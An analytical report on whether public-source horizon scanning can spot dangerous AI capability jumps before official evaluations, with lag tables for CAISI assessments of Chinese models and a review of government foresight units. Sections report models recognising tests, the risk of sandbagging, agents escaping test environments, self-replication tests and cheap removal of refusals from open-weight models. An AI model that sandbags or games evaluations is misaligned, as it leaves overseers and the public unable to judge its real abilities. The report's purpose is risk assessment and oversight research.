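# Can open-source horizon scanning detect dangerous AI capability jumps before formal evaluations do?

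## What counts as a capability jump, a formal evaluation and an early warning?

The Government Analysis Function's *horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts* defines horizon scanning as "a systematic approach to detecting signs of change early". Governments use it to plan for new technologies, epidemics and economic shifts. The British civil service works from a longer definition in Sir Jon Day's 2013 review, which appears in the Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight 2025* (2025). Under that definition, a scanner examines information systematically for threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities beyond the current parliament.

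Horizon scanning has to work much faster when applied to artificial intelligence, because new models arrive every few weeks and people want warning of things that may happen this quarter. Its sources include preprints (research papers posted before journal review), code repositories, job advertisements and online forums. Meanwhile, AI companies and government institutes set up for the purpose test models directly for dangerous abilities. These tests take time, and the results sometimes stay private, so someone who reads only public material might learn of a dangerous ability first. Whether that ever happens depends a good deal on how we define "dangerous", "jump" and "first".

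### Two meanings of "open source"

Open-source horizon scanning takes its name from intelligence analysis, where an open source is any information that a member of the public may lawfully read, such as a newspaper, a patent or a company's careers page. In programming, open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, applies the programming sense to AI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines open-source models as those whose code, parameters and training data anyone can obtain freely. "Public sources" is a less confusing term for the information that horizon scanning uses.

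Many models that the press calls open source are actually open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters but the developer keeps the training data private. Open weights matter for horizon scanning because outsiders can run the model on their own machines and post what they find. Less public information is available about a closed model, at least until its developer lets people use it.

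### Dangerous capabilities

This report concerns frontier models, which *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, defined as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. A dangerous capability is something such a model can do that could contribute to severe harm, through human misuse or the model's own actions. UK AISI tests whether models can find security flaws in software, help with sensitive work in chemistry and biology, and act autonomously, including by copying themselves onto other computers. Success on its simplified self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate unprompted. Most of these skills are dual-use, since engineers can also use a model that finds software flaws to fix them.

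For weapons, evaluators usually ask about "uplift", which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explains as the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows. One way to measure uplift is to give some people a model and others only the internet. In an AISI study of this kind, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure. The methods are still unsettled. NIST, the US standards agency, released draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only in November and is taking comments until 22 February.

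Laws and developers use different thresholds for when a capability is dangerous. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), California and New York law treats a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. In the company policies that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026, OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking depended on what a model can do, such as automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's depended on how much extra harm would follow. The same model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had dropped its undecided hacking category that February, though it continued testing. A scanner who announces that a model has "become dangerous"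 therefore has to specify beforehand whose threshold they are using. Otherwise, they could adjust the threshold to fit whatever evidence turns up.

### Jumps, trends and releases

A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is clearly larger than the recent trend predicts. The research group AI Impacts uses a similar idea for technology in general. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance well beyond what extrapolating past progress would predict, and measures its size by the number of years the same gain would have taken at the past rate of progress.

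For example, UK AISI estimated, based on data to mid-2025, that the length of hacking-related tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, with length measured by how long a human expert would need. (Eight months is an upper bound, so the true pace may have been quicker.) Suppose the best model handles one-hour tasks. On this trend, the best model four months later would handle tasks of about 85 minutes. That would be steady progress, however alarming the tasks. If it could instead handle four-hour tasks, that would be a jump, because it would have made two doublings, or sixteen months of progress, in four months, putting it a year ahead of the trend.

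Very large jumps are rare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) lists ten events in the history of technology that were robustly worth more than a century of earlier progress, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. Because the group went looking for such cases, the list can't reliably show how often they happen. Its threshold is also far higher than safety requires, since a hacking ability that arrives even one year early could catch defenders unprepared.

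A new release is not necessarily a capability jump. Companies release models for commercial reasons, and the newest is not always the strongest. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after o1, yet on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and o1 at its high setting scores 2.28. A scanner who raised an alarm at every release would therefore raise some false alarms.

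That scale is also one of the better attempts to tell a jump from a trend. Individual benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) soon become too easy, so Ho and colleagues, who work at the research organisation Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, joined 38 of them together. Their model is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is a model's capability, D a benchmark's difficulty, α how steeply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. Fitting this to 1,324 scores from 179 models gives every model a place on one line, and the leading models moved up that line by about 0.55 units a year. To find a change of pace, the method fits two straight segments to the leading models and compares their slopes.

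In simulations with moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months when all models sped up together. Noisier data greatly delayed detection. In simulations with no speed-up, the method still reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average, and the authors recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation. The method looks for a change in pace, whereas a single model far above the trend line may be a one-off, but both can meet the definition of a jump.

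Another weakness of an overall index is that it may rise smoothly while a dangerous skill appears suddenly, or jump while the skill improves gradually. Average performance improves fairly predictably as developers add computing power, but the UK government paper found specific abilities much harder to foresee. It cited cases where a skill seemed to appear abruptly, though researchers disagree about how to interpret them.

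### Who runs formal evaluations

A formal evaluation is a structured test of a model's dangerous capabilities by its developer, a government institute or an independent evaluator. Developers test first because they have the model. They usually publish the results in a "system card", a document released with the model, but these results often rely on internal tests that outsiders cannot check, as Anterola and colleagues complain.

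Britain's institute, AISI, was founded in 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time of its trends report. Its methods include automatically marked questions, simulated computer networks and trials with human participants. Its American counterpart is part of NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began as the AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop. Most of its published work is under the name CAISI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which also announced Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as new testing partners. Its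 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit and the best-known independent evaluator. It developed the method of measuring models by the length of the tasks they can finish, which AISI used for the hacking figures above.

An official assessment is a formal evaluation that a government body has published, such as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the two institutes issued on 23 July. A system card counts as a formal evaluation but not as an official assessment. Someone who reads a system card on release day may learn of a capability weeks before the official assessment, but still learns of it from a formal evaluation, so such cases need to be counted separately.

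### Five dates and the lead time between them

"Before" needs two dates, and there are at least five to choose from.

The date a capability first exists is the least clear, because what a model can do depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the best performance from it with prompts, tools and computing budget. Much of that effort goes into scaffolds, software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. UK AISI found that on a software engineering benchmark in late 2024, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with the leading model using a minimal scaffold. So a model may become able to do something three months after its release without any change to its parameters.

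Then the developer learns of it, usually through internal testing. But according to the UK government paper, researchers and users frequently found abilities that testing before release had missed. In those cases, the public may know as soon as the company does.

A government may learn of a capability jump in private. CAISI tests models before release, often in versions with weakened safeguards, and its agreements allow for work in classified settings. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers, on a voluntary basis, to give federal officials certain new models as much as 30 days ahead of other partners, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The order also set up classified benchmarking of hacking ability. The testing procedure itself can be secret too. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but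 had still not released it in September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The first public signal may appear before or after any of these. The official assessment comes last, if at all. In June 2026, US Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Kimi K3 assessment came out three weeks later, so any halt was not total, but a completed test may still not lead to a public report.

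Lead time is the number of days from the first public signal to the official assessment, and it is positive when the public signal came first. It depends heavily on that choice of end point. In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model that can break into well-defended networks, and a customer with early access posts a convincing demonstration.

| Event | Date | Days relative to the public signal |
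|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | 1 March | −50 |
| The developer's tests find it | 10 March | −41 |
| Government testers confirm it in private | 5 April | −15 |
| The customer posts the demonstration | 20 April | 0 |
| The government institute publishes its assessment | 1 June | +42 |

The lead time is 42 days, which makes scanning look like a success, but the public signal came 15 days after the government privately knew of the capability and 41 days after the developer did. All three figures are correct, and they matter to different people. The customer's post gives six weeks of warning to a hospital's security team or a government with no access agreement. It gives the officials who ran the test nothing new, except perhaps the knowledge that the information is now public.

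A long lead time may reflect slow testing by an institute more than good scanning, so the speed of official testing needs to be measured separately. Outsiders can rarely tell when a capability was first known privately, so most of the lead times they can calculate run to the date of publication, which is the comparison most favorable to scanning.

### Grades of signal and the hindsight rule

Public signals also differ in how much they establish. An existence signal, such as an unfamiliar model name in a code repository, is evidence that a new model or project exists. A direction signal, such as a series of job advertisements for people who find software flaws, is evidence of the kind of ability a developer is pursuing. A capability signal, such as the customer's demonstration in the invented case, is evidence that a system can already do a specific dangerous thing.

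Mixing the grades of signal makes it too easy for horizon scanning to appear faster than formal evaluation. Institutes mostly publish assessments of models that the public already knows about, so an existence signal nearly always comes before the official assessment, even though it contains no information about danger.

The top grade is harder to reach than it looks, most clearly in biology. Anterola and colleagues report that models had reached the ceiling on some tests of biological knowledge while their measured help with a whole dangerous task stayed low and uneven. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just under the company's marker of 2. Its successor, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no published margins of error, so the rise and the dip may both be noise. On this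 evidence, a forum post about a model's superb biology exam results would not be a capability signal.

Finally, a signal counts as an early warning only if a scanner could have singled it out at the time, since after any surprise someone can find an old post or preprint that pointed to it. The item had to be public and findable, and it had to stand out from similar items that came to nothing. False alarms matter as much as hits because this last condition rules out the most candidates.

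When Ho and colleagues ran their method on historical benchmark data in late 2025, it dated an acceleration to April 2024, with the leading models' yearly gain rising from 0.352 units to 0.689. The change showed up because of models released later, so public data did not provide a warning in April 2024. A straight-line forecast from the start of September 2024, five months after the supposed break, would still have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Even with all the later data, the acceleration was 1.95-fold, just under the twofold threshold they had set for raising an alarm.

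## How soon after a model appears do formal evaluations report?

To beat the official testers, a scanner has to detect a dangerous capability after a model first appears publicly and before the official assessment comes out. That gap is easiest to measure for Chinese models, because CAISI generally gets them when everyone else does and publishes its findings on a known date. The first of these reports, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out on 30 September 2025 and covered three DeepSeek models. CAISI published an evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking that December and at least four more reports in 2026.

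Two of the 2026 reports concern models from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. CAISI (2026) says it finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July. Tabbit (2026), a website that collects AI test results, gives 17 July as the publication date, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) does include a stock market value from that day. Z.ai announced the next model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August and released the weights on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

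| Model | First public | Official assessment | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 30–60 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 |
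| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 (20 from the weights) |

Most of the 253 days between R1's release and its published evaluation passed before anyone asked for a test. R1 had been out for six months when President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

Without R1, the evidence that the lag is shrinking is weak. The four reports of 2026 took 7, 31, 7 and 34 days. The two 7-day reports were also narrower. CAISI and UK AISI labelled their Kimi K3 report preliminary, and the DeepSeek V4 Pro report covered abilities and cost, whereas the slower GLM-5.2 report also included tests of the model's safeguards and resistance to hijacking. Six reports from one institute are too few to separate the effect of breadth from the effects of staffing, priorities or luck. The table also includes only models that CAISI chose to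 assess. The others get no official assessment, so a scanner has no deadline to beat for them.

When CAISI chooses to evaluate a Chinese model, a reasonable estimate is that its report will appear one to five weeks after the model's release. Some of that time may be spent preparing the report for publication. CAISI finished evaluating GLM-5.2 nine days before the report came out, so officials had the results for more than a quarter of the 31 days between the model's release and the report.

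A launch announcement shows only that a model exists, so a scanner has to find evidence of what the model can do before the formal evaluation is published. One week gives outsiders little time to get a large model running, try it on something difficult and post a result that others can check, so five weeks is a more realistic target.

### Who reported first on GLM-5.3

The first warning about GLM-5.3 came from its developer, Z.ai. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that, on the day of the announcement, Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would withhold the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, Z.ai's score rose from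 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 for GLM-5.3.

CAISI then took 34 days to publish, and judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, published their analysis on 29 September, 46 days after the announcement. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. Irregular's results reached the press only on 29 October, in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published its evaluation a day later, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

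CAISI reported later than the developer but sooner than the other outside testers. A scanner who read Z.ai's announcement carefully would have had a warning a month before the official assessment. But that warning came from Z.ai's own testing and depended on the company choosing to share it. With GLM-5.2 two months earlier, Z.ai had published no results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has recommended that the US Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major model release, according to *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), 虎嗅网's Chinese account of the think tank's report. None of the reports in the table would have met that deadline. If official testers did meet it, a scanner would have almost no time to report first after a release, so any useful signal would have to come before the launch.

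Formal evaluations of closed models can give early warning about open-weight ones. In July 2026, in its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking, UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leaders. In internal tests, it had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If the pattern holds, a test showing that a closed model can do something dangerous gives several months' notice that a freely downloadable model will do it too. That notice is longer than any lag in the table except R1's.

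### Testing before release

Governments can test American models before the public can use them, if the developer allows it. In the United States, this access rests mainly on CAISI's agreements with five companies and on the voluntary sharing called for in June's executive order. NIST renegotiated the older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. Testers from other parts of the government can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, gives regular feedback.

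UK AISI also depends on developers, who give it online access to versions of their models, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. Its trends report leaves out the names of models and companies, and it withholds the details of its most sensitive tests. An outsider can learn from the report that some model passed a milestone in 2025, but often not which model or when the institute found out.

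The newest commitments are voluntary too. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general, on 29 September 2026. The terms include independent audits, and President Trump plans a ten-person oversight board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Audits might well make companies more careful, but they would give the public earlier warning only if someone published the findings quickly.

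The two arrangements cover different companies. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but hasn't signed the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but weren't among the five testing partners announced by May. Chinese developers are outside both, and most publish little about their own safety testing. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch day. The companies may have run other tests privately, and many of the 857 models were presumably too weak to need much testing. Even so, scanning has the most room to help with Chinese models, because scanners and officials usually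 get access to them on the same day, whereas officials may have had a closed American model for weeks before scanners can start.

### How CAISI turns answers into a score

CAISI reduces a model's results to a single number with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions, then estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In CAISI (2026)'s evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the chance that a model solves a task is

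p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use. Their formula also lets scores rise more steeply on some benchmarks than on others. CAISI leaves that out because the simpler version predicts results well.

The published scores use a stretched scale on which every 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by three. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times as high. Take a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. Its ability equals the task's difficulty, and its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then 12.5 to 1, which means θ − δ is about 2.5 and

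p = σ(2.5) ≈ 0.93

so GPT-5.5 should solve the task about 93% of the time. On a harder task, which V4 Pro solves only 5% of the time, GPT-5.5 should manage about 40%.

Comparing such scores over time shows how far one country's models trail another's. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, though the company's own results suggested about two months.

The weighting matters more than the formula to someone watching for dangerous abilities. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In the V4 Pro evaluation, hacking made up a fifth of the score and was measured by a single benchmark of 285 puzzles. CAISI ran the model on a sample of them and used the formula to estimate the overall result.

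The GLM-5.2 report gives a separate score for hacking. GLM-5.2 resembled an American model from December 2025 overall, but one from February 2026 in hacking. A warning system that used only the overall score would have underestimated its hacking ability by two months.

### What a week of testing found in Kimi K3

The Kimi K3 assessment best shows how much testers can learn quickly. UK AISI and CAISI published it four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights, so defenders had a little warning before anyone could download the model. Moonshot's hosting setup limited the two institutes to some of their hacking tests. NIST therefore based K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error than for other models.

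ExploitBench's 41 tasks are built on recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In each task, a model gets a flaw and has to turn it into the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, which the strongest models reached on an average of 20 tasks.

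The other main test was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. They warned that the simulation has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a planted route to the end.

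One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of K3's success rate, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10%, the testers had a 35% chance (0.9^10) of seeing ten failures in a row and missing the ability altogether. They would then have reported that K3 never completed the simulation, and a successful run later posted by a hobbyist would have looked like a new discovery.

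Even the benchmark scores vary a little between reports. CAISI's own report from the previous week gives GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench instead of 24%. Different settings or scoring could explain the discrepancy, but it is a third as large as the gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so a difference of a few points between two models shouldn't set off an alarm by itself.

### What prompt evaluations can miss

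Fast reports leave little time for elicitation. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools it gave a leading model, which raised the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Those two weeks are twice the interval between release and report for V4 Pro or Kimi K3. The improved setup could also match the old one's 25% success rate using about 13% as many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. An attacker with a good setup might therefore need only a few hundred dollars for an attack that would seem to cost thousands based on a hurried test.

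Smaller testing choices also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. On ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark, Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 rose from 105 with a two-hour limit to 130 with six hours. Testers can catch some mistakes by first reproducing a developer's published scores, as CAISI does. This shows they have set the model up properly, but it doesn't show how much better a determined user might do. UK AISI says it may be underestimating what models can do, because it often can't fine-tune them (train them further on chosen examples) and doesn't give them as much computing time as possible.

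Safeguards can also hide a model's ability. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained-in refusals intact, although anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, estimates that removing them from Z.ai's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The refusals probably made little difference to the hacking results, because GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the ten attack-building tasks CAISI used to check for them. The model did refuse some sensitive biology requests, so a test with the refusals in place could be a less reliable measure of its ability in that field.

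An accurate assessment can still go out of date quickly. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July. Four weeks later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which more than doubled the ExploitBench score. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai credits all of its gains to further training. Outsiders can also train a downloaded model further or give it better tools, though few could match what Z.ai did. An official result therefore describes only the version and setup that were tested. Public sources have an advantage here because users keep trying new tools on a model long after the institutes have moved on to the next one.

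The last difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. In the worst case, it would deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and seem safer than it is. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Chinese models had gone, within a few months, from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models did. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

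For the trends report, UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model reasoning about sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose, though in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. But models can sandbag when told to, and the institute's detection methods became less accurate when it tried them on a larger model doing a more complex task. If models began to sandbag unprompted, their ordinary users might see the hidden ability before the testers did.

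## How well have government horizon-scanning units done?

Governments were reading public sources for early signs of change long before they tested AI models. Singapore's defence ministry set up a Risk Detection and Scenario Planning Office in 1991, and Britain and Canada have permanent foresight units, whose officials study possible futures and advise departments. The record of such units should help show whether this kind of reading can give early warning of dangerous AI, but it is hard to judge because they have rarely compared their warnings with what happened.

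The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025. Its sources include *Scan of scans*, in which the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI collected 64 published technology scans. The OECD found that practice varies widely, from single government units to international initiatives. It also found that early signals are difficult to interpret and that robust standards are needed. Without shared standards, it is hard to tell whether one unit's warnings are better than another's.

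### From a question to a decision

A scanning exercise starts with a question and with what officials already believe. Under the *Foresight Training Manual* of Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, staff collect current assumptions through interviews and research, then set them aside to test later. In AI, one such assumption might be that freely downloadable models will stay a year behind the leading models.

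Scanners then look for weak signals. Policy Horizons Canada's *Scanning in the Horizons Foresight Method* (2018) defines these as developments that would be very disruptive but that people think are unlikely or can't put a probability on. The only evidence may be one or two incidents. The early search covers society, technology, the economy, the environment and governance, because surprises tend to come from outside an organisation's usual concerns. Later searches are narrower.

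By this definition, most weak signals should fail to come true. If a unit collects 50 signals that each have a 5% chance of coming true, it should expect two or three to do so, and the other 47 or so aren't evidence of bad work. A ministry planning for the next decade can tolerate that hit rate, but a list of 50 signals is little help to a testing institute deciding which model to examine this week.

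So the unit has to filter. On the form in the Government Office for Science's *Horizon Scanning* (2024), a scanner describes one signal and the evidence for it, rates the scale of its impact and the certainty of the outcome from 1 to 5, and gives a time horizon. The form's example horizons are "next 5 years" and "10+ years", so a model that could break into hospital networks next month and one that might do so in 2031 would both fall under "next 5 years".

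Policy Horizons Canada (2018) advises scanners to share what they find, seek supporting evidence, watch for patterns, and search for signals that would fill any apparent gaps in those patterns. Searching for specific signals can turn up things that a general search would miss, but anyone who searches thousands of preprints and forum posts for a missing piece will probably find something that fits, whether or not the pattern is real.

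Analysts then interpret the remaining signals. Those at Policy Horizons combine related signals into a one-page "insight" that describes a change and why it could matter, and use diagrams to trace its possible consequences. The method in the OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* adds patent analysis, crowd forecasting and generative AI to the search, then uses structured exercises to explore how the risks might interact.

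Larger projects bring in outside experts. For its 2024 report on possible disruptions, Policy Horizons surveyed about 2,000 people in its network, and 491 replied, according to a government answer to parliament on openparliament.ca. They rated 35 disruptions from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact, and estimated how many years away each was. Just over half of the respondents worked for the federal government. A survey like this is useful for learning what a network of experts believes, but only about a quarter of the network replied, and many of those who did may have been reading the same news.

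Finally, the report has to reach someone who can act on it. The School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021) describes how Canada and Singapore arrange this. In Canada, a committee of deputy ministers, the most senior civil servants, oversees Policy Horizons. The Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, connects the unit's findings to policy. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures has belonged to the strategy group in the Prime Minister's Office since 2015, and foresight skills help civil servants there win promotion.

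### What anyone has measured

According to the School of International Futures, Policy Horizons judges its influence by feedback from its steering committee and other users, and by how much work departments request. These are reasonable measures of whether officials value the unit, but not of whether its reports are accurate. Singapore is reputed to have the world's most developed foresight system, but the case study supports this by citing the country's institutions, training and senior backing rather than a count of warnings that came true.

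When a member of the Canadian parliament asked what lessons Policy Horizons had learned from the disruptions report, the government replied that it hadn't yet held a lessons-learned exercise because the report had only come out in May 2024. That was reasonable at the time, since many of the disruptions were years away. But the survey did produce ratings of likelihood and timing that someone could check later, which few foresight documents offer.

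A more thorough review is the Bank of England's *IEO evaluation of horizon scanning* (2025), by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Office. The evaluators spoke to more than 75 staff and 21 outside organisations, and examined ten years of the Bank's scanning material on AI and geopolitics. They found that a committee at the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, received regular scanning updates, but found little evidence that scanning informed planning within the Bank's directorates. They chose to assess structures and processes rather than whether particular judgements were right, so their AI case study doesn't show whether the Bank's scanners anticipated any developments in AI.

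Parliament was harsher in 2014, when the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views* criticised a new scanning programme run from the Cabinet Office. The committee argued that the government gave only a marginal role to the expert unit it already had in the Government Office for Science. The committee blamed the unit's limited effect on policy largely on its location in the business department, away from the centre of government. Reviews of British and Australasian scanning were already finding a lack of meaningful evaluation in 2013 and 2014.

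Use may have improved since then. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that departments across government have used an earlier set of AI scenarios to test their policies, and that demand is steady. The office is describing its own work and gives no examples of decisions that changed, but its account suggests that people read the scenarios.

Speed is easier to check because documents have dates. The Canadian disruptions report took three staff about 11 months, including the first presentations to departments. The British office developed its first AI scenarios in 2023 and published the full set in April 2025. Policy Horizons Canada's *AI could empower non-state actors and overwhelm security organizations*, published in 2025, described GPT-4 Turbo as the model then considered the most powerful. Its source was a leaderboard accessed on 19 February 2024, and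 OpenAI had released its stronger o1 model before the brief was published. The brief's general warning that AI was making attacks cheaper and easier has held up much better than its description of the technology.

CAISI usually publishes its evaluation of a Chinese model one to five weeks after release, so a unit working at this pace will not detect a specific capability before CAISI does. The units weren't set up to do that. The Bank's evaluators found that central foresight teams in other organisations often have just two people, and that where parts of the Bank set a time frame for their scanning, it was most often two to five years. If foresight units have an advantage over formal evaluations, it must be in identifying, years ahead, which kinds of ability to worry about.

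### Scoring the British paper of October 2023

The Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2025) contains enough statements about the future to score a few against events. Officials wrote it in October 2023 and updated the web version in April 2025, but the text still describes the AI of 2023. A statement counts as right here if it came true by the date given, or by late 2026 if there was no date.

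| Statement in October 2023 | What had happened by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Some experts expect models to solve more complex mathematics | They did, by a wide margin | Right, undated |
| Models could become able to tell testing from deployment | Leading American and Chinese models often recognise tests | Right, undated |
| Systems with better planning and memory will come out before 2024 | Models accepted much longer inputs by November 2023, but planning was still weak | Half right |
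| More capable agents will require substantial research | Agents went from tasks of minutes to tasks of hours within two years | Too vague to score |
| Open-source models will not catch up with the leading companies | Open-weight models were still months behind in mid-2026 | Right so far |
| Demand for good language data may exceed supply by 2026, which could hamper progress | Progress did not slow | Feared effect did not happen |

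The mathematics statement was an easy one. In 2023, GPT-4 scored in the bottom 20% on the AMC 10, an American school competition. By July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard, and models have since gone far beyond that. The paper was right about the direction but gave no indication that progress would be this fast.

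The statement about tests is the most impressive. It appeared in a list of possible future abilities and cited existing research, so officials had picked up an idea that researchers were already discussing. By mid-2026, both American and Chinese models were recognising when they were being tested. The paper also named self-replication and escaping human oversight among the abilities that could make AI an existential threat. Models have since become much better at UK AISI's simplified self-replication tests. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, described recent incidents of AI agents escaping their test environments. These were good direction signals, published well before the abilities became a practical problem.

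The half-right statement had less than three months to come true. The paper treated longer inputs as a partial form of memory, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, announced in November 2023, could take in about 300 pages at once. Planning is harder to judge, but METR's measurements suggest that it improved later. According to the Government Office for Science, leading models in March 2024 could finish software tasks that take people around 4 minutes about half the time. By February 2026, they had the same success rate on tasks that take people around 12 hours.

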